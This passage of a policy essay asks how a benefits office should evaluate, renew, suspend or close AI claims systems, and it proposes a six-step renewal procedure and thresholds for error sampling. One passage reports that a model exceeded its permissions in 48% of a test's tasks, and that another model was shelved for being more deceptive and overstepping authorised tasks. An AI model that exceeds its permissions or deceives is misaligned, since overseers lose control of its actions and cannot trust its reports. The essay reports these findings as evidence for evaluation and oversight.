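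Newer models are much better, which should reduce the amount of redoing, but comparable figures are scarce. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, introduced a harder benchmark of valuable professional work, on which the best model scored 12%. The accompanying leaderboard, SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, includes the cost per task. The benchmark deliberately leaves out government and insurance, so it offers little guidance to a benefits office. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two that lead its capability rankings, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

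Artificial Analysis' cost per task appears to include the price of running the model but not the cost of a person's time. A buyer can't tell from that figure how much checking the output will need, and the checking may cost far more than the model.

Laboratories sometimes compete on how well a model stays within its instructions. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model needed about 47% less time per task than GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of computer use. It also reports how often each model exceeded its permissions in a test with difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the permissions test itself, but publishing the result lets buyers compare models on something besides speed.

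Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of such tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as people intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

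OpenAI withheld the model because it didn't meet the alignment standard, regardless of how much it would have saved users. OpenAI also lost fairly little by shelving it. The company already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November at a 20% lower price. No customer had built a service around the shelved model or dismissed staff because of it. OpenAI also set the standard and judged the result, so outsiders can't tell how close a model has to come to meeting the standard before the company releases it.

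### A renewal procedure

The office needs a similar standard for systems already in use, which are harder to stop. The procedure below uses the earlier example of an office that makes 100,000 decisions a year and allows at most 2% of them to be wrong. The other numbers are suggestions.

1. **Keep a comparison group.** Throughout the contract, the office sends a random 1% of cases to caseworkers who don't use the system. At £12 a case this costs £12,000 a year. It shows what manual work would cost and achieve now, which may differ from three years ago, and it keeps some staff in practice.

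2. **Start nine months before the contract ends.** With less time, the office may have to renew because it can't arrange a replacement.

3. **Measure everything again.** An independent auditor takes new samples and estimates the saving, the error rate and the catch rate. The pilot's figures don't count. The saving should include licences, maintenance, staff training and time spent checking. Parker reports that social workers differed significantly in how long they spent checking AI transcripts, so the auditor should time this at each site.

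4. **Compare the alternatives.** These include manual work, the same system with more or less review, and any product that has come onto the market since the office signed.

5. **Let a panel decide.** It could consist of an operations manager, a finance official, an experienced caseworker from another office and someone from an advice charity. The project's sponsor and supplier can give evidence but have no vote. If the panel is tied, the contract ends.

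6. **Publish the decision and the reasons.** Other offices can then learn from it, and researchers can find out whether savings decide which systems survive.

Some problems need action before renewal, so a named official outside the project should have authority to suspend the system without asking the finance team. Only the panel should be able to restart it. Every three months, caseworkers re-examine 400 randomly selected decisions, which costs about £19,000 a year.

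| What happens | What the office does |
|---|---|
| 14 or more of the 400 decisions are wrong | Suspends automatic decisions and looks for the cause |
| 10 to 13 are wrong | Checks 1,000 new cases and suspends automatic decisions if 29 or more are wrong |
| Government lawyers advise that the method may be unlawful | Suspends its use until they have settled the question |
| Staff fail the drill for urgent cases | Restores staffing and repeats the drill before any renewal |
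| The supplier changes the model | Tests the new version before using it on claims |
| The system loses money in two independent measurements, with mistakes priced in | Closes it |
| Two attempts to fix the same fault fail | Closes it |

If a system's true error rate is 1.5%, fewer than one sample in 200 would contain 14 or more mistakes. If the rate had risen to 4%, about three samples in four would reach that number and trigger a suspension. Requiring two measurements before closing a system on cost grounds protects a good system from being closed because of one unlucky result.

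Closing a system doesn't undo its decisions. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners left past decisions in place after abandoning an algorithm. British exam boards were an exception, because they replaced every grade set by an algorithm in 2020 with one based on teachers' assessments. An office that closes a claims system should have caseworkers decide the refused claims again, starting with people who may have lost their income or their home. To do this, it has to keep those claimants' records and contact details after the supplier has gone.
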